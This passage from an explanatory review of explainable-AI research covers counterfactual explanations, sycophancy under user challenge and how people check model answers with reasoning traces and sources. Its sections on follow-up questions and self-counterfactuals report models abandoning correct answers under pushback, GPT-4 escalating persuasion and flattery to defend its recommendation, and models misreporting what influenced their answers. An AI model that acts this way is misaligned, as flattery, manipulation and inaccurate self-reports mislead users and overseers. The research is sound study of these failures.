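Part of the reason may be that the models were linear, which means they add up a fixed weight for each feature. Editing a feature therefore mostly shows users a weight that the highlights already indicate. Users can learn more from editing when features interact, as they do in the loan example. The 15 people in the pilot study also either barely touched the controls or played with them excessively. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

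Probing the model may even have drawn participants' attention to features they should not use. In one of the tasks about defendants, participants who had used the interactive display were more likely to list race and sex among the features that most influenced their own predictions. This finding is exploratory but worrying, because a lay user who sees a prediction change with a defendant's race may learn to use race as well, whereas an auditor may object to the model.

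*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested conversation as well as editing. Each of 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others could also use a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces to explore five kinds of explanation, including one that let them edit the application. The table shows what happened when people's first answers differed from the model's, along with their overall accuracy and average session length.

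| Interface | Overall accuracy | Switched when the model was right | Kept their answer when the model was wrong | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Scripted chat about the user's own criteria | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| Chat with a GPT-4 agent | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but every interface with explanations made people much more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. This effect was strongest with the most fluent chat, whose users were also the worst at identifying the features that mattered most to the model. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Participants had to view at least two explanations per case, so people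 who choose when to ask might respond differently.

These results are compatible with those for TalkToModel. Conversation can help people learn facts about a model, but those facts may not help them tell when it is wrong. Fok and Weld's theory predicts this for forecasts such as loan repayment and reoffending. Probing has more potential to help people detect unacceptable grounds for a decision, such as the penalty for part-time work, but neither experiment tested this.

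### Follow-up questions to a language model

Chatbot users can probe the model without special software by rewording a question or asking another one. But a chatbot's answer may vary by chance. Suppose that, for a certain set of symptoms, it recommends seeing a doctor 70% of the time and waiting 30% of the time. Two runs of the same question will then give different advice 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A user who changed the patient's age between runs could easily mistake this chance variation for an effect of age.

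To avoid this, the user can run both versions several times, each in a new chat so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. They should also change the age in the input rather than ask the chatbot what it would have said about an older patient, because its reply is only a prediction and may not match what it says when the age changes. Experiments need a similar comparison, and *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that one earlier study of how models respond to challenges had no control condition without pressure.

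Many users ask a model, "Are you sure?" In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), this question led models to change 4–11% of their answers, although it contains no information about the subject. When the user asserted something false, the models changed 15–34% of their answers. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to go along with the user.

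A changed answer can also be a correction. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects by answering small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Qwen3-4B, was initially right on 66% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. After the challenge, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers (about 90) and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones (about 147), so accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Lee gives a general formula, where *a* is the initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected and *k* the share of right answers abandoned:

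change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Challenging the model's answers raises its accuracy only if its initial accuracy *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), which is 76% for these rates. If a model with the same rates were initially right 90% of the time, challenging every answer would lower its accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Stronger models may have different rates, which would need to be measured before predicting how challenges affect their accuracy.

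The model also needs enough space in its reply to reason. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3% of its errors and the gain disappeared. An apology from the model is not evidence that it made an error. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, began 80% of its replies by conceding to the user but did not change most of its correct answers.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that challenges were much less useful for short factual questions. Of 81 wrong answers that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had already repeated once, asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the correct answer corrected 75–95%, but stating a plausible wrong answer also turned many right answers wrong. Lee's models may have corrected themselves more often because they could work through a set of options, while reasoning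 is less likely to help a model that has learned a false fact.

A user who suspects a particular error should avoid naming the suspected answer, because the model may just repeat it. Users of reasoning models can also compare the final answer with the written steps. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when strong reasoning models failed under repeated pushback, they most often changed to a wrong answer while their steps still supported the right one.

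Models can also defend an answer when users challenge it. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and found that GPT-4 escalated its persuasion when consultants challenged it. It first added statistics that supported its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised and flattered them without changing its conclusion, and then used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and their shared effort.

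Stephen Downes, a commentator on educational technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have a correct answer. If several brands were reasonable choices, GPT-4 was not necessarily defending an error. But the consultants still could not treat its persistence as evidence that the recommendation was good, since it could defend a bad one just as elaborately. Walsh reports advice to check facts outside the chat. For example, a consultant could ask which sales figures supported the choice of clothing brand and then look them up in the company's accounts.

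## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

Software can search for a change that would have led to a different decision, so a loan officer doesn't have to guess which changes to try by hand. The software can then present this change as an explanation: "With an income of €50,000 instead of €40,000, you would have got the loan." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people such explanations for every automated decision about them, favourable or not, to help them understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The paper argued that none of this requires describing the inside of the model.

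### How the search works

Suppose a lender calculates a score for each applicant and refuses anyone below zero:

score = 0.08 × income − 0.1 × debt − 2

Income and debt are in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 20 scores 3.2 − 2 − 2 = −0.8, so the lender refuses her. Either an income of 50 or debts of 12 would bring her score to zero.

Simple algebra gives these answers, but a neural network needs a search. Training a network means adjusting its weights to fit the data. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the applicant's data instead, looking for the version *x*′ that minimises

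λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

- *x* is the applicant's real data, and *x*′ is the changed version.
- *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the changed version, and *y*′ is the output she wanted, here a score of zero. The squared difference is the penalty for missing that target.
- *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the two versions, which keeps the change small.
- λ sets how much a miss counts compared with distance. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

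Whoever produces the explanation, usually the lender, chooses how to measure distance. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical applicant's value lies from the median, and adding up the results. Suppose this deviation is 10 for income and 5 for debt. Raising income by 10 is then a distance of 1 and cutting debt by 8 is a distance of 1.6, so the search returns the higher income. If the lender doesn't divide by the deviation, the distances are 10 and 8, and the search returns the lower debt. Squaring the changes favours several small ones over a single large one. Applied to the undivided changes, it gives an income of 43.9 and debts of 15.1, which is as true of the model as the other two answers.

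The search can also stop slightly short of the target. In the version that returns a higher income, setting λ to 10 gives an income of 49.2, which scores −0.06 and would still be refused. Setting λ to 100 gives 49.9. Developers should therefore run the final figures through the model before showing them to anyone. With a neural network, the search may settle on a counterfactual that is not the nearest, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

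### What one counterfactual can hide

The applicant's refusal has many counterfactuals. Any combination in which debt equals 0.8 × income − 20, such as an income of 45 with debts of 16, scores zero. If her file wrongly lists debts of 20 when she owes 10, her true score is 0.2 and she should have got the loan. But if the lender's explanation mentions only income, she has no reason to check the debt figure.

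A counterfactual can hide a forbidden factor in the same way. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They then looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. The counterfactuals for the two Black students raised their exam scores and changed their race to white, while those for the three white students changed only their exam scores, although the same network made all five predictions.

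The search keeps changes small, so it would change race only if that affected the prediction. A counterfactual that changes race is therefore evidence that the prediction for that person depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Someone worried about a particular factor can change only that factor and rerun the model, as the loan officer did with the applicant's sex. But Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than individual explanations do.

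### Refinements, and what they cost

Several counterfactuals are less likely than one to hide something or to name only things the applicant can't change. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) describes a way to generate a varied set. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, do this for a wider range of models, including neural networks. Their program, DiCE, chooses all the counterfactuals in a set together by minimising

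average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity

For a set of two counterfactuals, diversity is 1 − 1 / (1 + *D*)², where *D* is the distance between them. It is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if *D* is 1. On four datasets about income, credit and bail, DiCE found nearly as many distinct, working counterfactuals as the researchers requested, up to ten per case. These tended to be further from the original case than those from methods that ignored diversity.

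Some counterfactuals describe people who could not exist. In an early version of the law school example, the search gave one student a negative grade average and others a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data recorded race only as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by restricting race to those two values and choosing a better distance measure. DiCE can restrict each feature to a range and filter out combinations that break known causal rules, such as gaining a degree while getting younger. The search also needs a way to measure the distance between categories, such as different marital statuses. Seldon's *Counterfactual explanations with one-hot encoded categorical variables* computes this distance from the data's other features, the model's predictions, or both.

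A possible change may still be useless as advice. Researchers call changes that a person could make to get a better decision "algorithmic recourse." DiCE lets users list the features that may change, so a lender can rule out age and sex. But this also removes counterfactuals that could expose discrimination. When Mothilal and colleagues ran DiCE on a bail model without such limits, one defendant's counterfactuals included being white and facing a lesser charge. Neither was useful as advice, but the first raised doubts about the model. A lender should therefore run separate searches for applicants who want advice and for those who want to contest a decision.

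Recourse also depends on what else changes when the applicant acts. If she takes a job that pays 50 but borrows 4 to buy a car for it, her new score is 4 − 2.4 − 2 = −0.4, and the lender will refuse her again. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such causal links, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data without a causal model. This argument is reasonable for finding errors, because a typing error in the debt field has no effect on income, but it is weaker when the counterfactual serves as advice.

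The model may also change before the applicant comes back. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that existing methods tend to assume a fixed model and a world in which only the applicant's own actions change anything. Suppose the lender retrains its model and gets

score = 0.07 × income − 0.1 × debt − 1.6

The applicant's original data still scores −0.8. If she has cut her debts to 12, she now gets the loan, but if she has raised her income to 50, she scores −0.1 and does not. *ElliCE* (2026) addresses this problem by searching for changes that work across many models fitting the data almost equally well. An income of 51.5 would satisfy both formulas. Advising her to reach that figure is safer, but it overstates the income the original model required.

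### Which questions a counterfactual settles

Counterfactuals are most useful for checking what a model based its decision on. If changing only the details in a chest X-ray that reveal the hospital changed the model's diagnosis from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia", a radiologist would know that the model had relied on something irrelevant, though the patient might still have pneumonia.

Counterfactual explanations also help show how stable a decision is. If an extra €200 of income would have reversed a loan refusal, the decision was close. A large required change is less conclusive evidence of stability, because the search may have missed a smaller change that would have worked, or the lender may have excluded some changes from the search.

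Counterfactual explanations seldom show that a decision is correct. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks a person is more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. That person's birth month may indeed have changed the judgment, but this only describes how the believer judges people. Similarly, the lender's formula would have approved the applicant with an income of 50, but this doesn't show whether she would repay the loan on an income of 40 or 50. A counterfactual can, however, show that a decision was wrong when an input was wrong. If the applicant can prove that she owes 12 or less, the refusal was wrong by the lender's own rule.

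### What people learn from counterfactuals

By 2022, researchers had proposed more than 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations, but a review of 117 papers found that only 21% included any test with users. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites this review and reports its own controlled experiment with 127 people.

Participants used a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units drunk, drinking time, weight, sex, and whether the person had a full stomach. They predicted the app's verdict in 40 cases and saw its actual verdict after each, then predicted 40 new cases without feedback. In the first half, one group was also told after each case what change would have reversed the verdict, such as drinking three units instead of four. A second group got a causal explanation ("because he drank 4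 units"), and a third saw only the verdict. The table shows accuracy over both halves and total scores on two questionnaires.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, or about two cases in 40, compared with showing the verdict alone. They did not improve accuracy significantly more than causal explanations did, but people rated them as clearly more satisfying and trustworthy.

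People also found some features easier to learn than others. Whichever explanation they saw, they improved on sex and full stomach, which have only two values, in the second half, but not on weight, units or drinking time. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to understand that their credit score must go from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6. These labels would be less useful for checking the exact threshold.

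This experiment tested whether people could predict the app's verdicts, which always counted as correct, so it can't show whether counterfactuals help people catch errors. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study that comes closer to testing this, in which people using a simulated diabetes app saw explanations that contrasted its advice with an alternative. Compared with people who saw no explanations, those who saw contrasting rules felt they understood the app better but predicted its advice no more accurately. They also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

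User tests of counterfactual explanations are still rare, according to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026). It describes an online study in which people estimate house prices with help from an AI and different types of counterfactual. The researchers expected counterfactuals that give a range of values to increase understanding and reliance on the AI.

### Language models' counterfactuals about themselves

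Search software runs the model on each changed input, so it can confirm that a counterfactual works. A chatbot that is asked "What would have changed your answer?" normally replies without running this test. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. When a clinician asks what would have changed the rating to low risk, the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would have, but it might still rate him as high risk at 110.

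Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3, on three tasks with so few possible inputs that they could run the models on every one. The house price task had 1,600 combinations of floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. This let them find the nearest real counterfactual for each case and compare it with the one the model gave.

When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed far too much. All of o3's worked, but they changed the input more than necessary, on average by 16% to 50% of the full span of the data, depending on the task. When o3 had to say what would have made a house worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of rooms and floors. Such an answer is correct, but a user can learn almost nothing from it about the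 point at which the model's decision changes.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, the models often changed too little. On an income prediction task, the average share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the exact nearest counterfactual 15% of the time, up from 3%.

Poor arithmetic does not fully explain these failures, since o3 correctly picked the closest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials of a separate test. The researchers also read 30 reasoning traces from another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, on the house-price task. In these traces, the model treated the classifier as some other system and did not try to predict its own response. Telling it to make that prediction raised the share of working counterfactuals only from 21% to 23%.

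*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) also found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals. But larger models did much better in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), which asked ten open models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own classification of it. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Across all the tests, each doubling in model size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

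These edits mostly stayed close to the original text, but nobody can run a model on every possible film review to find the smallest edit that changes its classification. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would also change the verdict of almost any classifier, so a successful edit may reveal little about the model being tested. Kalyvas and colleagues had the models first list the words behind their classification. The edits then more closely matched the words people considered important, but they were not consistently better at reversing the classification. Users might well have found these explanations more convincing without good reason.

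A user can also ask the simpler question of whether a particular change would have altered the model's answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds odd behaviour in models and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In 26 of 30 responses, for example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the misleading names had probably caused it.

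The researchers used thousands of such tests to train two models to predict the effects of changes. They also gave the models prompts containing a hint, such as the user's own opinion, and asked whether removing the hint would change the answer. The table shows how often each model answered yes before and after training.

| Model and task | When the hint had changed the answer | When it had made little or no difference |
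|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, moral judgements | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, moral judgements | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered yes and the large one almost always answered no, so a user would have learned little from asking either. Training helped, but the large model still failed to report most of the hints that had influenced its answers. Both models answered without writing out any reasoning first, which may have made the task harder.

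Karvonen and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the transcripts of another model's conversations and asked it to predict which edits would matter. Adding any of three interpretability tools that describe a model's internal activity did not improve its predictions. One of these tools produces descriptions in plain sentences, but they stated the actual cause in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit mattered.

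Training may nevertheless tie a model's explanations to its own behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on fixed statements about how their original versions responded to cues such as hints, while limiting how far the models' behaviour could drift. Their behaviour still drifted somewhat, and where this made the training statements out of date, the models described their new behaviour correctly 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Without the limit on drift, their explanations fitted the original version better.

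It is still uncertain whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B was better than other models at predicting how changes to its own internal activity would affect its output. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data about one of them, both predicted that model's behaviour equally well. Even imperfect explanations may be useful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted models' responses to changed questions more accurately after reading the models' explanations.

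The clinician will learn more by rerunning the chatbot with the changed value than by asking it what the change would do. If repeated runs at 110 give "low risk", the clinician can try the value halfway between 110 and 135, then keep halving the range that contains the switch. Five halvings narrow the range to less than one unit, provided the answer switches only once. If it switches at 134, the "high risk" rating depends on a difference of about one unit, and two readings from the same patient often differ by more than that.

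## Reasoning traces, sources and other evidence shown with an answer

Running a question again takes time, and most people will judge a chatbot's answer by what is already on the screen. This may include a reasoning trace (the written steps that lead to the answer), a paragraph of justification, or links to sources. Each allows a different but incomplete check.

| What appears with the answer | What the user can check | What can still be wrong |
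|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Is each step valid? | The facts that the steps start from |
| Source or quoted passage | Does it support the claim? | The source itself, or the choice of passage |
| Two conflicting statements | Can both be true? | Either of them, or both |
| Arguments for and against | Which side has better evidence? | Facts that either argument makes up |
| Separate verdicts from parts of a system | Do the parts agree? | All of the parts, if they share a mistake |

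*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* describes a session in which ChatGPT was asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each square after it held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got this wrong because it assumed the wrong board size. A participant first judged the answer correct and found the mistake only after checking sources. Checking the arithmetic would not have been enough, because the doubling can be correct even when the board size is wrong.

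### Finding a mistake in a trace

In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine users of reasoning models said they sometimes or often read traces as a check. The researchers had picked people who knew these models well, so the share may be much lower among ordinary users. A trace can help even if it does not describe how the model reached its answer. The user needs to know whether each step holds, as with the path drawn through a maze.

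Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the layout of a trace affects how well people find mistakes in it. They had GPT-5 solve school arithmetic problems, logic puzzles, and factual questions that require combining several facts, each in six formats. They kept 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, so that differences in correctness would not affect the comparison of layouts. For nine of these problems, they planted a single error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, in some of the traces, producing 42 faulty traces.

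The 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, each worked on three problems. On one, they looked for errors in traces in all six formats, some of which contained a planted error. On the others, they answered questions about the structure of the traces and rated how easy each was to understand. In the table, a false alarm is a reported error in a correct trace.

| Format | What the user sees | Preferred overall | False alarms | Errors located | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
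|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The answer, without worked reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain steps | The reasoning, one step after another | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Majority vote | One of several attempts, with the level of agreement among them | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan-and-solve | A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Least-to-most | Smaller questions, answered in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
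| Template | A general method, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

People found errors best in plain steps, although plan-and-solve was narrowly the most popular format, chosen by 13 people against 11 for plain steps. The other percentages also come from few judgements, because each person searched only one trace per format. The false-alarm rates are consistent with two mistakes on 26 correct traces for plain steps and five on 26 for plan-and-solve, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance. People seem to have missed or misplaced one of 22 planted errors in plain steps, compared with more than four in ten in plan-and-solve traces.

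Sixteen of the 50 participants named least-to-most as the best format for critical evaluation, more than chose any other. They were partly right, since participants located 90.5% of the errors in that format but also raised the most false alarms with it. A false alarm wastes the user's time and may lead them to reject a correct answer.

Headings and plans made a trace's organisation easier to see. With plan-and-solve and the template, about 60% of responses identified a point where the reasoning shifted, compared with 48% for the direct answer. But participants hardly agreed on which step mattered most for the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, no format scored above 0.37, and the template scored 0.11. These layouts would therefore give little help in choosing which step to check to a user who had time for only one.

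Real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones. An error inserted into a sound trace tends to contradict the steps around it, whereas a model that has misread the question may write steps that are wrong but consistent with each other. The traces also averaged fewer than four steps and all came from GPT-5. Each format needed its own prompt, so wording and length varied along with layout. The experiment is a good reason to test plain steps first, but a developer whose model writes several pages of reasoning can't assume plain steps will work as well.

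### How often people open the evidence

A user who doubts a fact in a trace needs something outside the trace to check it against. In the think-aloud sessions where ChatGPT misjudged the Go board, 16 people answered three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine. They then repeated the questions while trying out follow-up prompts. Over both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. But ChatGPT often gave no sources unless asked, and participants rarely asked until the researchers showed them example prompts.

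The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, which was right on four of them. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), and some came with links to three real, relevant sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

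| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People with no support agreed with Theta more when it was wrong because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as a check should. But the effect was modest, and people with sources still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

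Of the 308 participants, 189 clicked on none of the sources. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open any. Across all questions with sources, people who opened one took about two minutes, compared with about one minute for those who did not. Careful people may both open more sources and answer more accurately, so opening sources may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

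Links also reassure people. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The benefit of relevant sources outweighed this effect. Irrelevant or invented references could reassure people just as much without helping them catch the error.

People are much more likely to open evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a model's verdicts on eight claims. Participants could open two passages that the model had used, each with one click and in the same window. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. For each claim, all participants could accept the verdict or choose to do more research.

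Of these participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Explanations replaced some of this reading. Among participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% of those who saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty and 57% of those who saw one of its verdict. When asked what they had based their decisions on, people named the passages 67.8% of the time and the explanation 51.8%.

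Participants accepted 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, and the explanations made no significant difference to either rate. These results are hard to compare with those for Theta, which look far worse. Participants who chose to do more research did not have to say whether the claim was true, so declining a wrong verdict did not necessarily mean they had spotted the error. Every group had access to the passages, so the experiment cannot show how much the passages improved people's decisions. Embedding the passages is only one possible reason that participants opened them so often, since their task was to judge the model's verdicts.

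Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources so that participants' opinions of them would not affect the results. Participants complained about this and looked for other signs of quality, most often statistics. A passage full of numbers could therefore seem credible regardless of who wrote it. Participants who trusted the system less tended to use the evidence more, but the correlation was weak. The paper's other results on trust are puzzling, because trust correlated with greater acceptance of the model's verdicts overall, but with lower acceptance within each of the three groups.

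The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, by a member of the same team, concludes that explanations complement evidence rather than replace it. It also presents CLUE, a method that links the two by picking out phrases that agree or conflict in the claim and the passages, then having the model explain how these agreements and conflicts affect its certainty.

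One of the claims in the experiment was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. The explanation of the model's verdict quoted a passage saying that a windmill on a good site could generate that much within three years. The explanation of its uncertainty, produced with CLUE, cited a match between "expended to" in a passage and "invested in building" in the claim. A reader can judge the claim from the quoted passage, but the matching words are of little help. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. The thesis notes that such fragments may leave out context that people need.

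### Contradictions and opposing arguments

A reader can sometimes catch an error without opening a source, by noticing that an explanation contradicts itself. This was people's main defence in an early experiment on ChatGPT's explanations, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). In it, 80 people judged claims that others had written from Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was right about 78% of the claims. The table gives people's accuracy in each of five groups.

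| What people saw with the claim | When ChatGPT's explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation were right only 35% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Adding the passages hardly helped. Accuracy rose to 43%, an increase that could be due to chance, even though people spent as long on each claim as those who had only the passages. Each group had just 16 people, so small differences in the table mean little, but the harm from wrong explanations was large enough to detect.

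People who recognized that an explanation was wrong most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers can notice the contradiction without knowing who Hughes was.

The experiment with Theta included similar cases. For instance, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as 430 million. Dividing the first number by the second gives just under half. People often missed or ignored such contradictions, agreeing with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions occurred in only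 three of the 12 questions and the researchers had not planted them, so those questions may have differed in other ways too.

Software could help by marking conflicting statements, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* suggests. But users may then think an explanation with no marks has been checked and found correct. Nine of Theta's 12 wrong explanations were consistent, and these misled people the most.

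A developer can also produce a conflict by having the model argue both sides. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT's single explanation got wrong. It lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% on the claims the explanation got right, because they no longer had a verdict to follow and the model could argue well for the wrong side. People did about as well in both cases with the passages alone. Parrish and colleagues had also found that opposing arguments did not help people answer questions about a long text.

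One of the false claims was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third of all time in wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim put him third, its argument against put him fifth, and both cited Wikipedia. Participants mostly decided such cases by which argument seemed stronger, which is a poor way to check a ranking. But the two arguments disagree about one fact that anyone could look up. An interface could mark that fact and show the passage that settles it, though this experiment did not test that.

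### When parts of a system agree or disagree

Some systems combine several kinds of input, and their developers could show users the verdict based on each input alone. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people, who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications (such as mileage), and from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and some also saw the two separate verdicts, explanations, or both.

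The researchers selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Participants therefore could not use agreement to judge whether the advice was correct.

| What people saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts agreed but were hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
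| Separate verdicts agreed and were shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Separate verdicts disagreed but were hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Separate verdicts disagreed and were shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Explanations made people accept more correct advice, but there was no sign that they helped people recognise wrong advice. Because the advice was usually right, accepting more of it raised overall accuracy. Accuracy was 61.8% for people who saw only the combined verdict and 66.9% for those who also saw the separate verdicts and explanations, while accepting all the advice would have given 75%.

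Participants who saw the two verdicts agree treated the agreement as confirmation, so they rejected fewer of the model's errors. Both verdicts came from the same model and could easily share a mistake. A second opinion is more useful when it comes from a source with different weaknesses, such as a mechanic's report on the car.

Visible disagreement, by contrast, changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people may not have known how to interpret it, since the interface did not tell them whether disagreement was a warning sign and each explanation covered only its own part of the evidence. A car may look well kept in photographs but have too many kilometres on it for the price. Both assessments can be sensible, and the buyer has no rule for deciding between them. The error about Brazil is different because the reader can see that the figures rule out the answer.

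In a real system, disagreement between the parts may well predict errors, and users who find out how their cases turned out could learn to treat it as a warning. Participants in this experiment got no such feedback. A developer with enough past cases could calculate how often the advice is right when the parts disagree and show users that figure.

### What to show, in what order, and at what length

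The choice of what to show depends partly on which mistake would do more harm. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 answers, and people respond to it as they did to Theta. If the developer removes the explanations and keeps the sources, people will wrongly reject about six more of the right answers (90 × 0.065 = 5.9) and wrongly accept about one fewer of the wrong ones (10 × 0.087 = 0.9). Removing the explanations is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may be true of a drug dose, but it is unlikely for a trivia question. People may respond differently to a model that is usually right, so a developer would need to measure these rates again.

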